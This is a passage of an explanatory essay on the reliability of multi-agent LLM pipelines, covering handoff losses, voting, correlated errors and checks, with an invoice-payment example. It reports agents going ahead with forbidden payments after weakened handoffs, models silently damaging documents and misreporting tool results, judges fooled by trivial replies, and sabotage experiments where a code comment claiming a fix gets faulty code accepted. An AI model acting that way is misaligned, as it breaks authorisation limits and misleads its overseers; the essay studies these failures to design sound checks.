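The 40-point figure shouldn't be generalized far, because the study's models had at most 24 billion parameters, the benchmarks were mathematical, and each stage received a single message. In the one usable comparison outside mathematics, on a simple task with letters, the loss was smaller in all four pairings of model and pipeline. According to the paper on re-derivability, none of the widely used agent frameworks passes on only the previous message by default. But a system that runs out of space for its history, or keeps information from a sub-agent for security reasons, may come close to doing so.

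There is now evidence that much stronger models also lose information at handoffs. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 56 small games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters, which was enough for the game's designer to state all its rules.

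The chains failed to pass on 19% to 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. For the two GPT-6 models just named, the losses were 19% and 26%. After eight games, a chain usually performed about as well as the single agent had after four.

Liu then separated the possible causes. A new agent given the complete record of earlier games did about as well as one that had played them all, so changing the agent did no harm. Shortening the record to 300 characters did some harm. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record instead, a note of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol, on the ten games where each had lost most. Telling the writer to revise the old note or keep a list of confirmed facts made little difference. A clue that seems useless after one game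 may reveal a rule when combined with a clue from the next, but the first clue is lost if the agent that saw it left it out of the note.

A requirement can also be weakened without being left out. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents office tasks with a missing approval. A reviewing agent always spotted the gap, but the handoff might then describe the approval as a formality to be completed later, and the next agent went ahead without it. In the invoice system, "do not pay until someone confirms the new bank account" could become "bank account confirmation pending".

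Sun and colleagues tested one set of handoffs that weakened a requirement and found that the next agent attempted a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When they restored the full statement of what was missing, who could approve it and what to do meanwhile, the rate fell to zero. These rates don't measure how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers designed many of the handoffs to weaken the requirement. In their tests, a light summary weakened it in 25% of cases and led to no forbidden actions.

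Agents seem to leave out necessary facts more often than they invent rules, although the two studies that measured these rates used different tasks and models. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator that builds AI applications with the help of sub-agents failed to give its coding sub-agent necessary information in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). On tasks that involved compliance reviews, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for rules that agents had made up when summarising their own work. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3% respectively.

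All the successful repairs need an intact original to go back to, and repeated editing by models can damage that original. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. The errors were few but severe, and the models didn't report them. An invoice system should therefore keep the scanned page where no agent can change it, and let agents edit only copies.

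### An agent compared with a form

If handoffs lose information, one response is to give the model fewer choices about what to write. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compares three ways of using a model for static analysis, the examination of a program's code without running it. In each, a user asks a question in plain English, such as how a customer's input reaches a database. In the first, the model writes a query in an analysis tool's specialised language. In the second, the model fills in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary code turns the form into a query. In the third, an agent calls analysis tools one after another and writes up an answer.

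On 20 tasks, with three attempts at each, Qwen 2.5 72B was right 43.3% of the time when it wrote the query, 58.3% with the form and 25.0% as an agent. As an agent, it used about eight times as many tokens as with the form and solved no task that it couldn't also solve with the form.

The product formula may not fully explain this result. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and Narasimhan notes that even 90% accuracy per step would reduce success to about 60%. The actual success rate was 25%, which compounding alone would produce if accuracy were about 75% per step. Nobody measured the accuracy of the steps, and Narasimhan acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate compounding.

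Other differences could account for much of the gap. The agent ran out of steps in 8 of its 60 attempts. It sometimes got the right result from a tool and then misreported it in its answer, which is a kind of handoff error. But it also lost marks for formatting, and a more lenient marking rule raised its score to 35.0%. Narasimhan wrote the code behind the form by hand to cover every task in the benchmark, an advantage the form would lose on an unexpected question. The model is also old, and later ones are much better at using tools.

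The study supports a narrower point about design. When a developer knows in advance what information the next stage needs, a form with required fields is a good way to make sure it is passed on. A reader that must fill in "amount already paid" is less likely to leave out the deposit. However, the two smallest models produced an invalid form in 35% to 47% of attempts. An invalid form at least stops the pipeline, whereas a fluent but incomplete message continues to the next stage.

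### What a test of one stage leaves out

When the checker was tested on its own, a clerk typed the records and would have included the deposit without thinking about it. In service, the reader writes the records and may leave the deposit out. The checker can therefore do worse in service than on its test, even if the reader never writes anything false.

A test that looks only for false statements can miss omissions. In Liu's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes stated about half of the facts correctly and only 6% wrongly, so such a test would have rated them highly. It is better to grade a message by whether the next stage can do its job with it, which requires first deciding what the next stage is.

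Companies can find these faults without waiting for wrong payments. They can run the checker on records the reader produced, and change the amounts in 100 of those records to see how many wrong payments result. They can also show the original invoice to one stage at a time and see where accuracy rises. If it rises sharply when the payer sees the invoice, something the payer needs is getting lost at an earlier point, even if the reader and checker score well.

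These results can quickly go out of date, however. On gemma-3-12B, changing one stage's instruction altered the whole pipeline's accuracy by about 30 points while every other stage remained the same. An edit to the reader's prompt is therefore a reason to retest the checker and the payer, even if they haven't changed.

Checking only the final payments would not be enough either. Sun and colleagues gave some agents the weakened handoffs and an instruction to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the handoffs were as misleading as before. An end-to-end test would have passed nearly all of these runs, and the next agent to read the same handoff without that instruction could still have sent the money.

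## Voting among repeated calls

A developer who can't make a model call more accurate can repeat it and accept the most common answer. If the invoice reader drops a zero through a random error, two more readings of the same page will probably include it and outvote the mistake. This is the strongest argument that a reliable system doesn't need reliable models, and it long predates language models.

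The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a version for computing machines, which he presented at the California Institute of Technology in 1952 and published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). His machines were circuits of simple logic gates that each sometimes give the wrong output. Enough redundancy can drive the chance of error down to zero, according to Leverentz and Thomas's summary in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (2018). But the gates have to meet a minimum standard of reliability. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

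### How MAKER votes

Meyerson and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in a system called MAKER, which gives each model call a single step of a task. The call receives the instructions and the current state of the task. It returns one action and the resulting state, and MAKER passes that state to the next call.

MAKER samples several replies for each step. It discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, counts identical answers as votes for the same candidate, and stops when one candidate is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, three identical replies settle a step. If the third reply disagrees with the first two, two more votes for the leader end the voting at four to one.

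To calculate how often the right answer wins, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with one another. Let p be the probability that a single reply is right. For every order of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image order in which the wrong answer wins by the same score. The winner always has k more votes than the loser, so the order that favours the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Those are the odds that the right answer wins, and therefore

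probability that the step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99% and k is 3, the odds that the vote is correct are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.004% without voting. Over a million steps, the success rate is only 36% with k = 3 but 99% with k = 4. Each extra vote of margin makes errors about 99 times rarer, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

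The table shows the smallest k that gives a 95% chance of completing the whole chain.

| Accuracy of one call | k for 1,000 steps | k for a million steps | Average calls per step, for a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | about 3 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | about 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | about 10 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | about 210 |

The average number of calls per step is roughly k/(2p − 1). Better models are still worth having, because a component that is right 60% of the time needs about 50 times as many calls as one that is right 99% of the time.

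Each call also has to cover few steps. If one call covers many, two replies rarely count as votes for the same answer, because they must match at every step. At 99% accuracy per step, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, for a given k, the total cost is multiplied by about 2.7 if each call covers 100 steps and by about 23,000 if each covers 1,000. With one step per call, the cost of a task with s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps.

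### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

They measured how accurately several models made single moves on a random sample of positions, then used the formulas to predict what each model would cost for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest predicted cost. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both runs, which suggested that its mistakes were mostly random.

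With gpt-4.1-mini and k = 3, MAKER made every move correctly. The model normally got about one move in 1,000 wrong, so without voting it would almost certainly have failed within 10,000 moves. The experiment is a clear counterexample to Reliability First, at least if "highly reliable" means reliable enough to finish the task without help. It also supports Measurement First, because the researchers needed the model's measured accuracy to choose k.

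Discarding bad replies helped prevent wrong votes from coinciding. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. One such reply treated a disk underneath another as movable, listed three legal moves where the instructions specified one, and repeated the same arguments until it ran out of space. Such replies were too rare to change the average accuracy much. But when long and badly formatted replies were included, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than chance would produce. By discarding a suspicious reply, MAKER can ask again instead of counting a vote that may be wrong.

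One move, number 10,241, needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 instead of disk 2. These replies gave the same move but different results, so MAKER counted them as votes for two candidates, which made it easier for the right answer to win. The researchers found no apparent reason why this move was so much harder than the others.

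### What made the puzzle suitable

The prompt contained a rule that determined the correct move in every position, so the model never had to plan. Each call needed only the position and the previous move, so a correct handoff couldn't leave anything out. Ordinary code could count the votes because all correct answers to a call were identical.

The invoice reader comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because its record has fixed fields that code can compare. An agent that writes to a supplier about a missing order number doesn't, because two good letters will be worded differently. The company can't send a payment three times to see which result is most common, so for the payer it would have to hold the vote on the payment instruction before the banking software carries it out.

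Meyerson and colleagues accept that tasks requiring plans or ideas would need a more general method. In a small experiment, they had agents vote on how to split up a multiplication as well as on the answers to its parts. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers in every problem and two six-digit numbers in about 95% of problems.

The benefit of voting also depends on which steps are voted on. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code, through 196 dependent tool calls. One copy of the model, the driver, chose the calls and carried four long numbers from each call to the next. Other copies, the workers, did the arithmetic, and a vote among three samples decided each result. Voting removed most of the workers' errors. When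 a run still failed, it was nearly always because the driver, whose actions were not voted on, had copied a number wrongly or skipped a call.

Voting on the driver's output might not have solved the problem either. In seven long runs, the driver skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64 rounds. If repeated runs tend to make the same mistake in the same place, a majority may agree on it.

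### Steps that stay wrong

The formula assumes that p is above one half at every step. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time at k = 3 and 2% of the time at k = 10. More voting then makes the system wrong more often. When the wrong replies differ from one another, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, but it still has to be the most likely answer.

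In the earlier example of a 1,000-step chain, voting with k = 3 gave a success rate of 99.9%. If each step had a one-in-1,000 chance of being one that the model always gets wrong, the chance that the chain contains no such step would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and no number of votes could raise the success rate above that. The model's average accuracy would fall only from 99% to about 98.9%, so an ordinary test of single steps would probably miss the problem.

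Voting therefore reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For the 1,000-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, fewer than about one step in 20,000 may be systematically wrong, however many votes the company pays for. To show this by testing alone, the company would need to test about 60,000 different steps and find no systematic errors.

The same reasoning applies to MAKER's preliminary test. A sample of 10,000 moves with no repeated error could not rule out that the model always got about 300 of the million moves wrong. There was good reason to expect few or no such moves, because every Hanoi move follows the same simple rule. But the evidence that there were none came from the full run.

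In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested a similar voting scheme on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides on a one-dimensional board. As in the Hanoi experiment, they put the winning strategy in the prompt, asked for one move per call and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the whole puzzle. The last column gives results for their own method, also called LEAD.

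| Pieces of each colour | Moves needed | No voting | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved a 288-move puzzle 96% of the time but never solved a 255-move one, so the number of moves did not determine success. The difference came from a few hard moves on which the model usually gave the same wrong answer. With o4-mini, voting solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

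Most of o4-mini's mistakes on this puzzle came from writing out the new board rather than choosing the move. On its hardest moves, it would leave out one piece from a long row of identical red pieces. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent this, though they didn't test it. A developer who finds a systematic error may therefore be able to fix it more efficiently by changing how the task is written than by adding votes.

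When the single-move replies disagree, LEAD has the model predict the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote among these longer predictions. A model can get a move wrong when it comes first in a reply but right when it comes a few moves later. With 13 pieces of each colour, this method raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%, but used about 4.7 times as many tokens as simple voting. It also gave up some of the isolation between steps that MAKER depends on.

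Errors also recur when the model has to make the plan. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined votes among workflow plans, including votes in which a correct plan was a candidate but lost. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in a separate run on 24 of 25 such tasks. Changing how the model generates plans sometimes helps. Two different methods chose the same wrong plan on only 5 of 22 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, but on 14 of 15 with Qwen3.5-9B.

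### A test with two calls

A company can find out fairly cheaply whether voting is likely to help. For decisions with two possible answers, such as the checker's "pay" or "hold", Yi Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that two independent calls on each of a set of cases with known answers are enough to set limits on how accurate a majority of three would be.

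Suppose the company runs the checker twice on 1,000 old invoices. The table gives three possible results, each with an average accuracy of 95%.

| Right both times | Right once | Wrong both times | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 903 | 94 | 3 | 99.1% to 99.2% |
| 920 | 60 | 20 | 95.6% to 97.8% |
| 940 | 20 | 40 | 94.4% to 96.0% |

Three votes remove most errors when nearly all of them are random slips, but if the checker usually repeats its mistakes, voting may gain one percentage point or make the results slightly worse. Under Liu's rule, three votes are certain to help a checker that is right more than half the time if cases with one right answer are more than twice as common as cases with none. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the 1,000 invoices are perfectly representative, so a real test would give somewhat wider limits.

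The assumption that slips on different steps are independent has some support. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern linking one model's errors on different questions when the answers were drawn independently. A pattern did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A developer who wants independent votes should therefore avoid reusing seeds or worked examples.

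### Programs that failed together

If copies of one component make the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to vote among components that different people built. Software engineers tried this long ago and called it N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority result. The method depends on the assumption that programs written independently will fail independently.

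*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether 27 independently written versions of one program would fail independently. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million automated tests, and a surprising number failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence assumption did not hold for the program they studied.

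Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the individual versions, which came from two universities, were extremely reliable, but that more than one version failed on the same input much more often than they had expected. One plausible explanation is that some inputs are difficult for anybody, so programmers who have never met make mistakes in handling the same inputs.

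The result shows that an engineer can't calculate the reliability of a group of versions by multiplying their failure rates. Extra versions can still help, since a majority can outvote a mistake that only one version makes. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, cost was always a major obstacle to writing several versions, and language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

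### Votes among different models

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models tended to fail on different moves of their puzzle, which suggests that a mixed group might do better than copies of one model. Larger studies are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

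Errors matched more often when two models came from the same company or had the same architecture. They also matched more often when both models were accurate, even if the two had nothing obvious in common. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. A company that switches to better models may therefore make fewer errors overall, but voting may remove a smaller share of them.

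*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

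Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls attention to the questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up a share β of the questions, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Developers usually report how strongly the errors of each pair of models are correlated, but Chen proves that these correlations can't determine β. To see why, suppose that three models, X, Y and Z, answer four questions.

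| Question | Models that fail in group A | Models that fail in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | none |
| 2 | X | X and Y |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | Y and Z |

In both groups, every model fails twice and every pair of models fails together once. But all three models fail together on one of the four questions in group A, and on none in group B. If the wrong answers match, a majority vote gets three questions right in group A and only one in group B. The pairwise figures therefore aren't enough to predict the result of a vote either.

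Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 problems, the true share could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of these problems may also have a wrong answer in the key, which would make every model seem to fail together. Chen had already found one marking fault that changed a model's score by 26 percentage points.

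The ceiling is also hard to reach. On a mixture of standard benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of the questions. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust on each question, and none closed more than a small fraction of that 4.4-point gap. Chen concludes that on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beats the best single model, and that any gain comes from adding models that fail on different questions.

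If the invoice company uses models from three providers, all three may read a smudged 7 as a 1. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the digit is a 1, because the smudge affects all three. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one reading must then be wrong, and the company can look at the page again.

### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for voting in business software. Their system, developed at the company Lyzr, splits a task into small actions and runs each one five times on a mixture of cheap models. It groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it collects more answers, up to 13 in all. In one example, the system found an overcharge of $234.18 on an invoice for $47,832.15.

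They report that voting reduces an error rate of 5% per action to 0.11% with five votes and to 3.4 errors per million with 13. The rate with 13 votes is the target of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing. But an appendix to the paper states that these error rates follow directly from the binomial formula for independent errors. The rates are therefore predictions that assume the models fail independently, and they offer no evidence that this assumption holds.

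The calculation also has problems. With 13 independent votes and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, while 3.4 is only the target. Three votes out of five is also exactly 60%, so three matching wrong answers among the first five would win immediately, and the system would never ask for the other eight.

Correlated errors make a much bigger difference. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. They also give a formula for the error rate with correlated errors:

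error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × p

If the correlation ρ is 0.08 and the error rate p of one call is 5%, the limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, even with 13 votes. Solving Patel and colleagues' formula for 3.4 errors per million with 13 votes gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005, yet they conclude that the system could tolerate about 0.99.

Even a correlation of 0.08 may be optimistic. Chen found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between models from different families on two sets of benchmark questions. Those tasks were different, and invoice arithmetic may well produce more random errors than difficult exam questions do. But at a correlation of 0.38, the same formula would give 19,000 errors per million, or 1.9%. That is still below the 5% error rate of a single call, so voting might be worth paying for.

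Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share. To rely on the figure of 3.4 per million, a company would have to measure it on the assembled system, which would take about 880,000 actions without an error. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, engineers can't run enough tests to show that the separately written versions in an N-version program fail independently.

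## Checks, retries and human review between stages

A vote can't correct a mistake that every call makes, but a check sometimes can, because it can use other evidence. If every call misreads the total on an invoice in the same way, adding up the items can still expose the error. The system can then ask for another attempt or pass the invoice to a clerk.

### How a check changes the arithmetic

Suppose the invoice reader gets 95% of records correct, and a check catches 90% of the wrong records but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 invoices, the reader gets 9,500 correct and 500 wrong. The check passes 9,025 of the correct records and 50 of the wrong ones, so about 99.4% of the accepted records are correct.

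In general, let p be the per-step accuracy, d the share of errors that the check catches, and f the share of good work that it rejects. Then

probability that accepted work is right = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The reader tries the 925 rejected invoices again. If each retry is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success, the formula holds for any number of rounds. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that this is an upper limit. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they can't make the accepted work more accurate.

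The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a check multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − f)/(1 − d). In the example, it turns odds of 19 to 1 into about 180 to 1. The table shows the effect on a chain of 20 steps, with f at 5% and a check after every step.

| Share of errors caught | Odds multiplied by | Chain's success if p is 95% | p needed for the chain to succeed 90% of the time |
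|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 36% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 58% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 90% | 95.2% |
| 99% | 95 | 99% | 67% |

How reliable a component must be depends on how good its check is. A very good check makes a mediocre component usable, but a weak one barely lowers the standard the component must meet.

Rejecting good work lowers accuracy only slightly when the system can retry. If f were 20% instead of 5%, the odds would still improve eightfold, though the system would need more attempts. Without a retry, rejected good work is lost. Iyengar describes an agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of software bugs in one attempt. When a model screened its patches and the agent had no second attempt, the figure fell to 25.1% because the screen rejected correct patches.

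### When the retry repeats the mistake

Now suppose the reader's 500 errors all come from pages it always misreads. The check lets 50 wrong records through, the reader produces the other 450 unchanged on the retry, and the check lets 45 of those through. If the system retries until something passes, all 500 eventually get through, and the accepted records are 95% right, the same as with no check. Sending each rejected record straight to a clerk would have stopped 450 of the 500 errors.

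A check that always gives the same verdict on the same record avoids this, but the reader would then retry those 450 invoices forever. Either way, the company needs a limit on retries and somewhere to send the invoices that fail.

Real retries fall between these extremes. Iyengar reports that one small model solved an average competition problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

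*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a good detector can achieve little when retries are poor. A model answered about 28% of 1,319 questions correctly. The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, and the model's second answer replaced each flagged one. This repaired 58 wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the 67 correct ones, for a net gain of eight. Retries at the usual 28% success rate would have repaired about 130. They did worse, evidently because the flagged questions were harder for the model.

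### When the checker has the same blind spot

A checker can also fail on the same inputs as the model it checks. Suppose both models misread certain smudged digits, so the checker always misses one in five of the reader's errors. Even if repeated checks caught every other error, at most 99.0% of the accepted records would be right, and a 20-step chain would succeed at most 81% of the time.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a checker whose chance of missing an error varies from one error to the next. The errors that survive the first check tend to be those the checker is likely to miss, so each further check catches a smaller share of the remaining errors. In Han's example, half of the answers are right at the start and a single check catches 70% of the errors. Five independent checks would bring the accepted answers to 99.8% accuracy. With a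 correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same error, five checks would bring them to only 95.3%, leaving about 20 times as many mistakes.

In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge multiplied the odds of success by about 1.84, and a majority vote of nine calls by about 1.79, so the extra calls did not help. On a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

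Han proposes using a different kind of checker or a different source of evidence. Changing the model may help, though the evidence is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

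Studies also disagree about how alike the best models are as checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading models together count as only about two independent votes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% to 21% of their errors when judging agents' research and coding. Both results may be right, since the models judged different material.

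A company therefore has to measure d itself, and Han points out that it must do so using the worker's own errors. Planted errors, like Song's, may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 90% of the reader's errors, the check has to catch 29 out of 29. A reader that errs on 5% of invoices makes 29 errors in about 580 invoices, but one that errs on 0.1% needs about 29,000 invoices to make that many.

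### Exact checks and a model's judgement

An exact check is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule. For example, a schema check confirms that a record has all the required fields in the right format, and a unit test runs a program on an input whose correct output is known. A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. If an exact check is written correctly, it catches every violation of its rule, and persuasive wording can't change the result.

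A model can check things that a schema check can't, such as whether a contract clause applies, but it is less dependable. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of replies that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. These are old models, but a schema check doesn't have this weakness.

The table converts some measured rates into odds. The last two rows come from *Checking the Checkers*.

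| Check | Errors caught | Good work rejected | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight model judges, MATH-500 | 49.3% | 6.9% | 1.8 |
| Majority of nine such calls | 46.6% | 4.5% | 1.8 |
| A language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 66.4% | 16.2% | 2.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model, on artificial errors | 98.0% | 39.2% | 30 |

The scoring model rejects nearly two-fifths of the good work but improves the odds far more than the others, which makes it attractive where retries take little time or compute. Checks also catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), which turns business problems into equations, has a model-based check that caught 95% of errors in the variables but 79% of those in the constraints.

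An exact check catches only the errors it covers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests check only a program's behaviour and are less comprehensive than proof checkers, so they can pass a faulty program. The share of faulty programs that pass depends on which model wrote them. Iyengar compared a benchmark's original tests with a stricter set and found that the original tests had passed 1.5% of the faulty programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

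Better workers seem to make subtler mistakes, which can cancel the benefit of an upgrade. Suppose the company replaces its 95% reader with a 98% one, and the check that caught 90% of the old reader's errors catches only 70% of the new one's. The odds that an accepted record is right fall from about 180 to 1 to about 155 to 1. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found the same tendency with model-based verifiers. It adds that a dashboard built on the verifier's own verdicts won't reveal the problem, because it counts the missed errors as successes.

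### What structural checks can exclude

In *PlanCompiler*, Harikumar (2026) tested how far exact checks can go when a model plans a data-processing job. The model, GPT-4o-mini, chooses from 25 prewritten building blocks, such as "read a spreadsheet" or "sort the rows", fills in their settings and puts them in order, but writes no code. A validator then checks the plan against seven rules. Every block must exist, every connection must join blocks in the plan, and the output type of one block must match the input type of the next. The plan may not contain loops, disconnected blocks or blocks with the wrong number of inputs, and every required setting must be filled in. Ordinary code turns the plan into a program only after the plan passes these checks.

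Harikumar counted a task as solved only if all three runs succeeded. PlanCompiler solved 278 of 300 tasks, compared with 202 for GPT-4.1 and 187 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when those models wrote code freely. Part of this advantage comes from its building blocks. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from misnaming a column of counts, while PlanCompiler's counting block always uses the name the benchmark required.

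The validator's checks were exact, but they caught only nine of the 22 failures (41%). In most of those nine plans, the model had confused a database with a file. The other 13 plans passed all seven rules and ran without an error, but produced the wrong output. In these, the model had done the counting inside a database query, which the validator didn't inspect.

The validator also checks that a setting is present, but not whether it is correct. In an early version, the sorting block used ascending order by default, so a plan that omitted a request for descending order ran normally and gave the wrong order. Harikumar made the direction a required setting, which exposes a missing direction but not a wrong one. An invoice system could likewise require a number in the field "amount already paid", but it would need the invoice itself to check whether €500 is correct.

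### Inspectors and coordinators

Some designs use another agent to check the work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sabotaged one agent at a time in six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or altered its messages directly. Scores fell by an average of 23.7 points in systems where agents worked in sequence, 10.5 where they talked as equals, and 5.5 where a higher-level agent compared the work of others.

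The researchers then tried two repairs: an inspector that reads and corrects every message, and a "challenger" instruction for each agent to question what it receives. The table shows the results for one linear system, in which an analyst, a coder and a tester write short programs.

| | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
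| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both repairs, the system recovered 96.4% of what it had lost to the rewritten instructions. This is strong evidence that a checker can compensate for a bad component in a pipeline, but the errors were artificial, so the inspector may not have had the weakness that produced them. An inspector also needs the right information, as the earlier experiments with hidden problems showed.

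Two details from the same study support using exact checks. Errors that broke the rules of the programming language did this linear system little harm, because it ran the code through a compiler. All six systems could accept faulty code if a comment in it claimed the bug was fixed.

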